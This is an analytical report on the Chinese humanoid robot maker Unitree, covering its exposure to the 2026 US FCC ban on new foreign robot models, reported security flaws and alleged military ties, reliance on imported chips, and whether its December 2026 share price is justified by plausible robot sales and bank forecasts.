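Chinese officials worry about overcrowding. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot makers. Over half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that too many near-identical products could leave less room for research. By August 2026, China had more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total.

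The government's support for humanoid robots is mostly compatible with its warning about crowding. In 2023 the industry ministry set a goal of two or three humanoid companies with global influence, supported by many specialised smaller firms. It never called for 150 makers of complete robots. But public support makes the field more attractive to newcomers, so the government is partly responsible for the crowding.

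A shake-out would probably help Unitree in the long run, because it is profitable and has plenty of cash. The short run could be difficult, since struggling companies often sell their inventory at a loss before they close. In its March draft prospectus, Unitree warned investors of "disorderly" competition. By May, 陈 reports, it had replaced that with a warning that its own lead might weaken.

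## How exposed is Unitree to foreign bans and security concerns?

Unitree made about 44% of its sales outside mainland China in 2025, and about 13% in the United States. Three days before Unitree launched the offering, the American government stopped authorising new models of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs. Unitree can still sell models already approved there, so the ban will cost it little at first, but more with each new robot it cannot sell to Americans.

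### Who buys the robots abroad

The table uses figures from Unitree's May prospectus. They cover its main business, which brings in about 99% of its revenue.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 69.9 | 171.6 | 944.5 |
| Overseas | 87.6 | 216.1 | 731.7 |
| Overseas share | 55.63% | 55.74% | 43.65% |

The overseas share of sales fell in 2025 even though overseas sales more than tripled, because mainland sales grew 5.5-fold. Unitree attributes the mainland growth to the Spring Festival gala and government support for robotics. Foreign customers still accounted for 40% of that year's growth in sales.

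The United States accounted for 13.3% of Unitree's 2025 revenue, according to the August prospectus, as cited in humanoid.guide's *Unitree prices Shanghai IPO at about $9 billion valuation*, a summary of a Reuters report. That is about 226 million yuan (about $34 million), or 31% of overseas sales.

Unitree's three biggest foreign customers in 2025, one in Europe and two in Asia, accounted for 17% of its overseas sales. No American customer made the top five, and the fifth-largest customer bought only 30 million yuan worth of products, so at least eight American customers must have shared the 226 million yuan in US sales. Some are presumably dealers, and most of the rest are probably laboratories and technology companies, as in China.

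Unitree runs its overseas business from China. As of May 2026, its only subsidiary outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, had not started operating. Most foreign customers pay in dollars, which adds currency risk. Exchange-rate movements cost Unitree 22.5 million yuan in 2025, about 3% of its overseas sales, after small gains in the two previous years.

### The American ban on new models

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers a national security risk, and it cannot authorise anything on that list.

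On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, it can make such additions only at the direction of national security authorities, according to its fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The direction came from a White House-convened group of government agencies, which had issued its findings on robots the day before, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

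The ban applied from the day of the announcement, but only to new models:

- New foreign-produced models generally cannot get authorisation, which keeps them off the American market.
- Shops and dealers may continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier.
- Owners may keep using the robots they have.
- Federal agencies may still buy and use foreign robots, as far as this rule is concerned.

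The definition covers humanoids, quadrupeds and other mobile robots that navigate on their own. It excludes fixed robots for industrial or medical use, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns of edge cases. Unitree's cheap two-armed upper body may be one of them, because it has no legs but the exclusion does not cover stationary robots for research or teaching.

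The ban depends on where a robot is produced, not on who owns its maker, so it also covers an American firm that builds humanoids in China. The FCC borrows its test from federal purchasing rules, which generally require American manufacture and a minimum share of American parts. Even a robot assembled in the United States could fail if most of its motors came from China. Quartz (2026) nevertheless describes the move as targeting China, which is right in practice because Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids.

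Humanoid.guide reports that Unitree has said its existing humanoids and robot dogs have American approvals but future models could be barred. The G1+, which Unitree launched almost seven weeks after the ban, is probably the first model whose status is unclear. If the FCC treats the G1+ as a new model, Americans cannot buy it unless Unitree obtained authorisation before 28 July or receives an exemption.

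For robots, only the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) can grant that exemption, called Conditional Approval. A Chinese company is unlikely to get it, especially one whose robots appear in the government's evidence. Unitree could in theory build robots in the United States, but the factory it is funding with money from the offering will be in Hangzhou.

Such a ban could hurt Unitree quickly. If the same rule had taken effect in July 2023, American customers could have bought the company's older robot dogs but none of its humanoids, because the first, the H1, came out that August. Two years later, humanoids brought in more than half of Unitree's revenue.

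Unitree also warned investors that it could lose its existing approvals. That would be much worse, because it would lose sales immediately. The FCC has not withdrawn approval from previously authorised robots.

### Tariffs, a Pentagon list and a bill

Several other measures could restrict Unitree's foreign sales, and they differ greatly in how far they have got.

| Measure | Effect on Unitree | Status |
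|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | Keeps new models out of the United States | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| American tariffs | Raise prices or lower margins | In force, with changing rates since 2025 |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Damages its reputation and can limit its business with the Pentagon | Unitree was on it only briefly in early 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Would stop the Pentagon buying certain foreign humanoids | Passed by the House in July 2026; not yet law on 11 August |
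| Chinese export controls | Restrict exports of some legged robots and related technology | Announced on 30 November 2026 |

Kharon, a company that researches security and sanctions risks, reported that the Pentagon briefly listed Unitree. The Pentagon also added and removed Alibaba and the carmaker BYD in the same episode. The listing is poor evidence against Unitree because the Pentagon withdrew it so quickly, but it does show that officials had gone as far as naming the company.

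The House of Representatives passed the GUARD Act (Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act) on 22 July as part of the annual defence bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The Act would partly close a gap in the FCC ban, which does not restrict federal purchases. The direct cost to Unitree would probably be small, since its American customers seem to be mostly laboratories and companies.

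Tariffs already affect what Americans pay. The distributor RobotShop charges $40,500 for an H2, including tariffs. That is over $10,000 more than the launch price KrASIA reported, though the distributor's markup must explain some of the gap. Unitree pays the import duty itself on some export orders, so a higher tariff reduces its margin on them unless it raises the price.

In May, Unitree told investors that its exports faced no major restrictions, but warned that the United States might raise tariffs further or blacklist the company. The ban that followed two months later was a different kind of measure, which did not require a finding against Unitree in particular.

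Beijing's export controls are also a risk. Unitree could need Chinese approval for a foreign sale even if the buyer's country allows it.

### What 2025 would have looked like with fewer foreign sales

A simple calculation of the size of the risk assumes that foreign sales earned Unitree's average gross margin of 60.4%, that the company would have spent just as much on research, marketing and administration without them, and that it paid 15% tax on the profit from those sales.

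| 2025, million yuan | Revenue | Change | Adjusted net profit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,699 | – | 591 | – |
| Without American sales | 1,473 | −13% | 475 | −20% |
| Without half of overseas sales | 1,333 | −22% | 403 | −32% |
| Without any overseas sales | 968 | −43% | 215 | −64% |

Unitree would have stayed profitable in every case. Even with no foreign customers, its revenue would have been almost two and a half times the 2024 total. Profit falls faster than revenue because running costs stay the same. The real loss could be larger if foreign buyers pay more than Chinese buyers for the same robots, or smaller if Unitree cut its foreign marketing.

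The second case covers restrictions beyond the American ban, such as European governments adopting similar rules. Unitree would lose half of its overseas sales, which is more than it sells in the United States.

Unitree's profit margin has shrunk since 2025, so it is less able to absorb the loss of its American customers. If they still accounted for 13.3% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, losing them would have cost about 111 million yuan of adjusted profit on the same assumptions, nearly a third of what Unitree earned in the period.

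None of this would happen immediately under the current American rule. Unitree might even sell more in the United States for a while, if laboratories order approved models before those models become outdated or the government changes its mind.

### What security researchers found

Someone could use a walking robot with cameras, microphones and a network connection to watch and listen to people, as with a hacked security camera, or could control its movements. Researchers have reported both kinds of weakness in Unitree's robots.

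The most serious security flaw became public in September 2025, when the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a vulnerability in the robots' Bluetooth connection that they named UniPwn. It gave an attacker full control of the computer in Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*, an attack could also spread from one robot to others nearby. That risk matters most to customers who keep several robots in one place, such as laboratories and rental firms.

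Researchers had earlier found that the Go1, Unitree's 2021 robot dog, connected to a remote-access service based in China. They found these robots on the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo in Canada. Such a service can be an ordinary maintenance tool, but owners who don't know about it can't decide whether to accept the risk.

The American government used findings like these to justify its ban. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists three incidents from the official determination:

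| Reported | Robots | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Foreign-made quadrupeds | View the cameras and take full control, through what may have been a pre-installed back door |
| September 2025 | Fleets of robots, which public reports identified as Unitree's | Take over one robot and look for others nearby |
| Early 2026 | Thousands of consumer robots in homes | See live video, hear audio and obtain maps of the home |

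K&L Gates names Unitree in only one of these three incidents, the one in September, so it would be wrong to blame the company for the thousands of hacked household robots.

The incidents are good evidence that the robots had serious flaws, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government planned or used those flaws. Careless engineering would produce the same Bluetooth flaw as a deliberate plan, and a flaw that lets any stranger nearby take control is an odd choice for a secret back door. The security argument against the robots does not depend on intent, though, because a robot that an outsider can take over is a risk in a power station even if the flaw was accidental.

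In late September 2025 Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. The update would help only owners who installed it, and by the company's account some fixes were still unfinished.

The risk chapter of Unitree's May prospectus lists 15 risks, from unsold inventory to the loss of contract workers, but none is about hacking of the robots or the data they collect. The omission is surprising for a company that sells to power grids, and it looks worse now that the American government has cited such security flaws in a ban on Unitree's future products.

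Customers can reduce the danger by keeping a robot on a separate network without internet access. This is fairly easy for a university laboratory, but harder for a household or for a company that wants its robot to send inspection data to a central office.

### The alleged military ties

In 2022 Unitree pledged "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so". Its prospectus describes its products as serving research, industry and consumers, and mentions no military uses. Kharon disputes this civilian description with two kinds of evidence.

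The first is that Unitree's robot dogs have taken part in drills with soldiers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Even if this is true, it does not show how the army got the robots. Unitree sells more than a third of its products through dealers and some through online shops, so a military unit could buy a robot dog without dealing with the company. Not every military use would break the pledge, either. A robot that carries only a camera on a reconnaissance exercise is not a weapon, though many people would still call it military equipment.

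Kharon's second argument concerns the "Robot Wolf", a four-legged combat machine that can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. Chinese state television showed it in an urban warfare exercise in March 2026 and reported that it can identify and aim at targets by itself, while a person makes the final decision to fire. Its maker, Wuba Intelligent Technology, belongs to a state-owned defence group.

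The connection to Unitree runs through another company:

1. In February 2026 Baweitong, a transport data and AI company in Hangzhou, signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba.
2. In March 2026 Baweitong and Unitree released a robot dog for firefighting reconnaissance.

Kharon also notes that one of Baweitong's state-owned investors is the train maker CRRC, which the Pentagon designated as a Chinese military company in 2021.

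This link is weak because two companies that both work with Baweitong do not necessarily work with each other, and a robot dog for firefighters has an obvious civilian purpose. Kharon reports no Unitree parts, software or staff in the Robot Wolf. A contract between Unitree and the army or Wuba, or a Unitree motor inside the Robot Wolf, would be much stronger evidence.

The drills are the more troubling of the two because they involve Unitree's own products. They also show a limit of the pledge, since a company that sells tens of thousands of programmable robots cannot monitor what every owner attaches to them. Unitree could make the pledge more credible by publishing how it screens customers and what it does when a buyer breaks the rules.

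The strength of the evidence may not matter much for Unitree's foreign sales. The Pentagon briefly put the company on its list anyway, and the FCC's ban would apply even if every allegation were false.

### Imported parts

Unitree makes its own motors and reducers, but it buys some foreign electronics through Chinese distributors. Imports made up about 20% of its spending on materials in the three years to 2025. At that share, its 2025 purchases of 794 million yuan would include roughly 159 million yuan (about $24 million) of imports.

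The prospectus does not list the imported brands. Kharon traced several of them by comparing Unitree's named suppliers with the products those suppliers sell:

| Supplier | What it sells to Unitree | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Plink AI Technology | Computing modules and development boards | Nvidia's Jetson range |
| Shanghai Yaoli Electronic Technology | Cameras and core boards | Intel's RealSense and NUC ranges |
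| Weikeng International Trade | Electronic components | American and European chip makers |

The Nvidia link is the best established, because Nvidia itself has named Unitree as an early user of Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots that it launched in August 2025. According to the prospectus, Unitree bought 4.3 million yuan of goods from Yaoli in 2023, 11.7 million in 2024 and 37.3 million in 2025. Yaoli was among its five largest suppliers each year. Yaoli's share of purchases fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, so Unitree had reduced its reliance on the company only slightly.

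Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Kharon that the 20% figure understates the dependence, because important parts also come from Japan and Germany. Share of spending is also a poor measure of dependence, because a robot's computer may be a small part of its cost, but the robot can't recognise a cup or keep its balance without one.

An American export ban on these chips would probably hurt the programmable robots most, since laboratories want onboard computers powerful enough to run their own AI models. Unitree says it keeps several sources for each type of material, and it had a large stock of parts at the end of 2025. Both would help it through a short interruption. Switching permanently to Chinese chips would take longer, because engineers would have to adapt the robots' software and test it again, and customers would have to do the same with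 theirs.

### American laboratories need the robots too

If Americans bought the same mix of products as everyone else, their 13.3% share of Unitree's 2025 sales would be about 690 humanoids and 3,060 robot dogs. The actual numbers are probably lower, because American laboratories tend to need the more expensive programmable versions. But even half that many humanoids would be more than the roughly 300 that Unitree estimates Figure and Agility Robotics together shipped worldwide that year.

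American robotics research relies on a Chinese supplier for much of its hardware. Apple's researchers tested their HALO system on a Unitree G1, and Nvidia chose a Unitree body for its reference humanoid. American developers may be unable to buy Nvidia's reference robot if the FCC had not authorised that body by 28 July.

These laboratories have time to adjust to the ban because they can keep their robots and order more of the approved models, and a G1 will remain useful for years. But their disadvantage will grow as researchers in China and Europe move to newer robots with better hands, cameras and motors. American manufacturers could fill the gap, and the ban gives them a reason to try, but they would have to bring their prices much closer to Unitree's to supply a typical university group.

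If American groups switch to another maker's robot, Unitree will lose both the revenue and much of the software they now write for its robots.

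## Can future sales justify the valuation?

Sales that Unitree could plausibly reach by 2028 would largely justify the offer price of 150.80 yuan a share, but not the midday price of 747.12 yuan on 1 December, which valued the company at 302.2 billion yuan (about $45 billion). Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025. On fairly ordinary assumptions, it would have to sell about 600,000 a year to earn enough profit to justify that valuation.

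### The ratios at three prices

At the offer price, Unitree's 404.46 million shares were worth 60,993 million yuan. Dividing that by the company's 2025 results, also in millions of yuan, gives the usual valuation ratios:

- Net profit: 60,993 ÷ 278.2 = 219
- Adjusted net profit: 60,993 ÷ 590.8 = 103
- Revenue: 60,993 ÷ 1,699 = 35.9

The first two figures differ mainly because of the charge for employee share awards. Unitree's issue notice also lists price-to-earnings ratios of 197 and 93, but these count only the shares that existed before the offering, so they understate the valuation by about a tenth.

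| Share price | Market capitalisation (billion yuan) | Times net profit | Times adjusted net profit | Times sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150.80 yuan (offer price) | 61.0 | 219 | 103 | 35.9 |
| 845 yuan (first close) | 341.8 | 1,228 | 579 | 201 |
| 747.12 yuan (1 December, midday) | 302.2 | 1,086 | 512 | 178 |

Newer results lower only some of these ratios. Unitree's revenue was about 2.35 billion yuan in the twelve months to September 2026, which lowers the December price-to-sales ratio to 129. But its adjusted profit for those months was only about 510 million yuan, which raises the ratio of price to adjusted profit to about 590.

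The notice compares Unitree with China's general equipment makers, which traded at 38.6 times profit in early August. At that multiple of its 2025 net profit, Unitree would have been worth 27 yuan a share. The comparison is poor because few makers of pumps or machine tools quadruple their revenue in a year, as Unitree did.

UBTech and Dobot are closer matches for Unitree. Both lost money in 2025, so the notice compares the companies by sales instead of profit. On 5 August, UBTech and Dobot traded at 19.4 and 20.1 times their 2025 revenue. At their average of 19.7, Unitree's shares would have cost 83 yuan each. Unitree deserved a higher ratio because it was profitable, and at the offer price its ratio was less than twice theirs. By 1 December, its ratio was nine times their August average, which is much harder to explain by better profits.

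### How JPMorgan got from 300 yuan to 995

The American bank JPMorgan made the best-known optimistic case on 25 October. It raised its rating on Unitree from underweight to overweight and its December 2027 price target from 300 to 995 yuan. The table uses the forecasts 龙 reported in *宇树评级从“低配”升至“增持”！摩根大通：物理AI“采纳曲线”可能提前*.

| JPMorgan's forecasts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, before the change | 14,163 | 26,226 | 41,552 |
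| Humanoids, after the change | 14,163 | 31,701 | 111,554 |
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 2.82 | 4.89 | 13.38 |
| Adjusted net profit (billion yuan) | 0.62 | 1.13 | 3.20 |

The bank did not change its 2026 sales forecast and raised its 2027 forecast by only a fifth, so the case for its higher target depends almost entirely on 2028 and later years.

After visiting an industrial fair, JPMorgan concluded that orders still came mainly from research, developers and small trials. Weeks later, it nearly tripled its sales forecast because of a conference in Hangzhou where Wang said the breakthrough in robotics might come within one to three years. His prediction is weak evidence for such a large increase, particularly since he founded the company and owns a fifth of it.

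JPMorgan attributed the upgrade to industry sales taking off sooner, but nearly all of the increase seems to come from giving Unitree a larger share of the market. The bank had expected Unitree to sell 41,552 humanoids in 2028, or 8% of a world market of about 519,000. It now expects 111,554, or 21% of a market of about 531,000. These market totals are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

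JPMorgan's target values Unitree at 30 times forecast 2028 sales of 13.38 billion yuan, which comes to 401 billion yuan, or about 993 yuan a share. JPMorgan based the multiple on listed companies and private funding rounds, including Agility's. It also argued that Unitree deserves a "scarcity premium" because stricter reviews may delay other robot makers' listings.

The shares are expensive even if the forecasts come true. On 23 November Unitree was worth 286 billion yuan, about 89 times the adjusted profit JPMorgan expects for 2028. At the 995-yuan target, the ratio would be 126. Valuing the company at 25 times that profit would put the shares at 198 yuan, and 40 times would put them at 317. Both are above the offer price but less than half the December price.

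Unitree may also struggle to build that many robots in time. The Swiss bank UBS says in its August report that the new factory will add capacity for 75,000 humanoids at full production. The project is supposed to take two years, so if it began at the listing, it would finish in August 2028. Unitree would then have to build many of that year's robots elsewhere.

To match JPMorgan's forecasts for 2026, Unitree needs fourth-quarter revenue of about 1.0 billion yuan, up 88% from a year earlier, and adjusted profit of about 267 million yuan, up 66%. Its adjusted profit fell year on year in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

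### How many robots would Unitree have to sell?

Instead of forecasting sales, one can start with the market value and ask what sales would support it. Suppose investors eventually pay 25 times profit for Unitree, a generous but unremarkable multiple for a company whose fastest growth is over. Suppose it also keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, close to its adjusted margin of 19% in the first nine months of 2026, and sells humanoids for an average of 100,000 yuan. Then:

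1. The profit needed is 302.2 billion ÷ 25 = 12.1 billion yuan a year.
2. The revenue needed is 12.1 billion ÷ 0.20 = 60.4 billion yuan, about 36 times the 2025 figure.
3. The sales needed are 60.4 billion ÷ 100,000 = 604,000 humanoids a year.

GGII expects global sales of 606,000 humanoids in 2030. In JPMorgan's *Robotics Webinar Takeaways* (2026), analyst Karen Li forecasts about 1.75 million, so Unitree would need roughly a third of the market. JPMorgan expects Unitree to have 12% in 2030, or about 210,000 robots if the July forecast still stands.

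The calculation leaves out revenue from robot dogs and components, which would slightly reduce the number of humanoids Unitree needs to sell. Even if that revenue reached 10 billion yuan a year, more than twelve times its 2025 level, Unitree would still need to sell about 504,000 humanoids. Counting the company's 7.35 billion yuan of cash would reduce the number even less.

The sales needed to justify the valuation rise the longer investors wait. For an investor to earn 10% a year until 2030, Unitree would have to be worth 442 billion yuan by then. On the same assumptions, that would take sales of 885,000 humanoids a year.

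The next table keeps the multiple at 25 and changes the average price and the profit margin.

| Humanoids needed per year | 10% margin | 20% margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of 50,000 yuan | 2,418,000 | 1,209,000 | 806,000 |
| Average price of 100,000 yuan | 1,209,000 | 604,000 | 403,000 |
| Average price of 166,400 yuan (2025 average) | 726,000 | 363,000 | 242,000 |

Halving either the price or the margin would halve the profit on each robot, but the price matters more because it could change by more. Unitree's adjusted margin was 35% in 2025, and a range from 10% to 35% covers most reasonable guesses about future margins. The average price could stay near its 2025 level or fall to less than a fifth of that, close to the R1's price of 29,900 yuan.

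A price cut also reduces the margin unless costs fall too. If a robot sells for 100,000 yuan and costs 80,000 in total, Unitree earns 20,000. Cutting the price by 10% at the same cost halves that profit, so Unitree must sell twice as many robots to earn the same amount.

Unitree has managed such price cuts well so far. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Knuhtsen and colleagues' article, estimates that the G1 still had a gross margin of 67% after its price fell from over $50,000 to $27,300. Elon Musk's forecast for Tesla's Optimus gives some hope that prices will not collapse across the industry. He expects each robot to cost about $30,000 at first and about $20,000 later, according to 中国基金报's *宇树科技大涨，重返3200亿元市值* (2026). The later figure, about 134,000 yuan, is well above the average price assumed here. But Optimus is a full-size robot, and Chinese competitors are more likely than Tesla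 to set the price of small ones.

Recent margins are less encouraging. UBS forecast a gross margin of 58% for 2026, but Unitree's was 54% in the first nine months. To meet UBS's forecasts for both margin and revenue, Unitree would need a gross margin of about 66% in the fourth quarter. UBS attributes part of the first-half decline to a factory move, whose effect should be temporary.

To justify the offer price, Unitree would need to sell about 122,000 humanoids a year at an average price of 100,000 yuan and a 20% margin. That is close to JPMorgan's optimistic forecast for 2028. The share price in December would require sales of five times as many.

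### Why several banks stayed near 350 yuan

JPMorgan's targets since October are well above those of the other banks:

| Bank | Date in 2026 | Rating | Target (yuan) | Implied value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura | 19 August | Buy | 370 | 150 |
| Bank of America | About early October | Underperform | 350 | 142 |
| JPMorgan | Before 25 October | Underweight | 300 | 121 |
| JPMorgan | 25 October | Overweight | 995 | 402 |
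| JPMorgan | 24 November | Overweight | 1,060 | 429 |
| Goldman Sachs | 26 November | Sell | 347.10 | 140 |

东方财富网's *小摩：人形机器人及实体AI进入加速执行阶段 上调宇树科技及优必选目标价* (2026) reports that JPMorgan raised its target price for Unitree a second time. The 1,060-yuan target comes from a machine-written news brief about Unitree, but it is consistent with the 713-yuan gap between Goldman Sachs's and JPMorgan's targets in the headline of 每日经济新闻's *高盛喊卖出、摩根大通喊买入！ 宇树科技引发多空激辩 目标价相差713元* (2026).

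Nomura rated Unitree a "buy", but the shares closed at 845 yuan on the day of its report, more than twice Nomura's target price. The rating therefore made sense only for someone who could still buy near the offer price. Bank of America, in its first report on Unitree, found the business broadly sound and objected mainly to the valuation.

Goldman made the most detailed sceptical argument. It expects worldwide humanoid shipments to grow from 75,000 in 2026 to 6.5 million in 2035, when the market would be worth $138 billion, according to an AI-generated 金融界 article, *高盛首次覆盖宇树科技给予“卖出”评级，目标价347.1元* (2026). Le Fil Robotique's *Pourquoi Goldman Sachs recommande de vendre Unitree Robotics* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report, gives the same price target. Goldman's doubts are about who will profit from this growth.

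Jacqueline Du, who leads Goldman's research on Chinese industrial technology, said the share price seemed to reflect assumptions that Unitree would be among the world's top three humanoid makers in 2035, sell more than 15% of all humanoids, and keep an operating margin of at least 25% in the long run. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue.

A rough calculation supports her reading of the price. If Unitree won 15% of the market Goldman forecasts for 2035, its sales would be about 139 billion yuan. With a 25% operating margin and 15% tax, its profit would be about 29 billion yuan, and at 25 times profit, the company would be worth about 740 billion. Someone who bought at the December price would then have earned about 10% a year, which is a decent return for a risky share but depends on everything going right.

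Du also said that Unitree had yet to prove it could hold its market share and margin when customers buy robots for productive work. UBS puts research and education at 76% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, but Goldman expects that segment to shrink from 26% of all humanoid shipments in 2026 to 2% in 2035, while industrial uses grow from 26% to 39%.

Two percent of 6.5 million robots is 130,000, which is still more than the 19,500 in 2026. If Unitree sold all of them at a profit of 20,000 yuan each, investors paying 25 times profit would value that business at 65 billion yuan, slightly more than the whole company was worth at the offer price. The other 237 billion yuan of the December valuation would have to come from sales to factories, shops, homes and other customers that Unitree has barely begun to supply.

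UBS was cautious for a similar reason. In August it thought a price of 54 times forecast 2027 sales fully reflected Unitree's lead in hardware, and that further gains would require clearer progress on the robots' "brain". UBS forecasts a profit of 1.22 billion yuan in 2028, while JPMorgan forecasts 3.20 billion. The December market value was about 248 times UBS's profit forecast for 2028.

CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026) reports that Unitree urged investors in late October to be cautious about the commercial prospects of humanoid robots, after its shares had risen by more than 60% in less than two weeks.

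### JPMorgan's reply to the doubts about profit

In a note on 29 October, JPMorgan responded to worries about falling profit by arguing that investors should care less about current margins than about whether Unitree keeps gaining market share, data and developers. The bank expects gross margin to remain under pressure because the company is putting its network of developers and partners ahead of short-term profit, according to 龙 in *在“ChatGPT时刻”到来前，宇树科技不急着赚钱*.

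The idea is that each robot in use exposes problems that Unitree can fix, and better robots attract more developers. A recent company event drew more than 3,000 people, and JPMorgan says Unitree is becoming the default partner for AI companies and universities that need to test models on real robots. A competitor with a better model but few robots in use would struggle to copy this quickly.

This is a fair answer to anyone who wants Unitree to cut research and report higher profits now, but it is a less persuasive answer to Goldman. A robot in a university laboratory produces data about research, and its owner may not share that data with Unitree. Factory buyers will care more about reliability and cost per task than about how many students learned to program a G1. Much of the advantage could disappear if another company's robot did the work better.

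JPMorgan recognises part of this problem. It says Unitree still has to prove that it can win repeat orders and earn money from its developer network, and that its robots can handle objects reliably and operate safely. A large repeat order from a manufacturer would support a target of 995 yuan better than another forecast by Wang would.

At Goldman's target of 347.10 yuan a share, Unitree would still be worth 140 billion yuan, more than twice its value at the offer price. On the assumptions used above, it would have to sell about 281,000 humanoids a year to support even that valuation. The shares rose 19.9% the day after Goldman's note, so the sceptics had little immediate effect on buyers.

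### Figure's $39 billion

Some investors justify Unitree's price by comparing it with Figure, which was valued at $39 billion in its last funding round, in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Unitree looks cheap on that comparison. Its valuation on 1 December was only about 16% higher than Figure's, although it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and estimates that Figure shipped about 150.

A comparison with Agility gives less support to Unitree's valuation. Agility also shipped about 150 humanoids by the same estimate, but its merger valued it at $2.5 billion, less than a fifteenth of Figure's valuation. Companies with similar shipments can have very different valuations because investors are paying for what they expect each company to become. Figure's valuation could also be too high, in which case it doesn't help justify Unitree's.

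A private valuation is also set differently from a public one. A few investors negotiate it in a funding round, and it remains the reported figure until the next round, however much the business or investors' mood changes. Unitree's share price changes every few seconds, and panic, rumours and borrowed money all affect it.

Private investors also often get protections, such as the buyback right that Unitree's earlier investors gave up before the listing. A share with such a right is worth more than an ordinary one, so multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. Figure's investors may have similar rights. People who bought Unitree's shares on the exchange have no such rights, but they can sell whenever the market is open.

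### Does the small float make the valuation meaningless?

At the December price, Unitree's tradable shares were worth 22.5 billion yuan, and the other 374 million shares were worth about 280 billion yuan on paper. On 26 October, about 11 million shares changed hands, which was 37.72% of the tradable shares but less than 3% of the company. Unitree's market capitalisation rose by about 19 billion yuan that day.

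The earlier owners would get far less than 280 billion yuan if they all sold at once, so Unitree's market capitalisation is a poor measure of what all its shares would fetch. Sceptics still have few shares to sell, and some of the demand may not depend on the price, since index funds buy shares because they are in the index. An exchange-traded fund that tracks an index of humanoid robot companies was among the ten largest holders of tradable shares at the end of September, according to 张 in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*.

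But every company's market capitalisation is based on the price of the small fraction of its shares that trade on a given day. Tradable and locked Unitree shares also carry the same claim on future profits, although Wang's have extra votes. If 747.12 yuan is a sensible price for one share, the small float does not make 302 billion yuan wrong for the company. The small float is still a reason to doubt that share price, which the sales calculation can test.

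The evidence is mixed on whether the shares are in a bubble, meaning that their price depends mainly on finding someone else to pay more. Rapid trading is one sign of a bubble. At the pace of 26 October, the whole float would change hands in less than three days, and people who hold shares that briefly are not waiting for profits in 2035. Wang Peng also told Zhang that the industry had yet to develop sustainable business models. But Unitree is profitable, its revenue is growing by more than 50% a year, and even the banks that advise selling the shares value them at more than twice the offer price.

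Unitree is most likely a good company, with speculation making up a large part of its share price. If the sceptical banks' targets are about right, speculation accounted for a little over half of the December price. The speculative part could be smaller if humanoids become useful as soon as Wang now hopes, or larger if robot prices keep falling faster than costs.

JPMorgan's target is for December 2027, four months after many of the earlier owners may become free to sell. By then, the scarcity that the bank counts in Unitree's favour may be much reduced.
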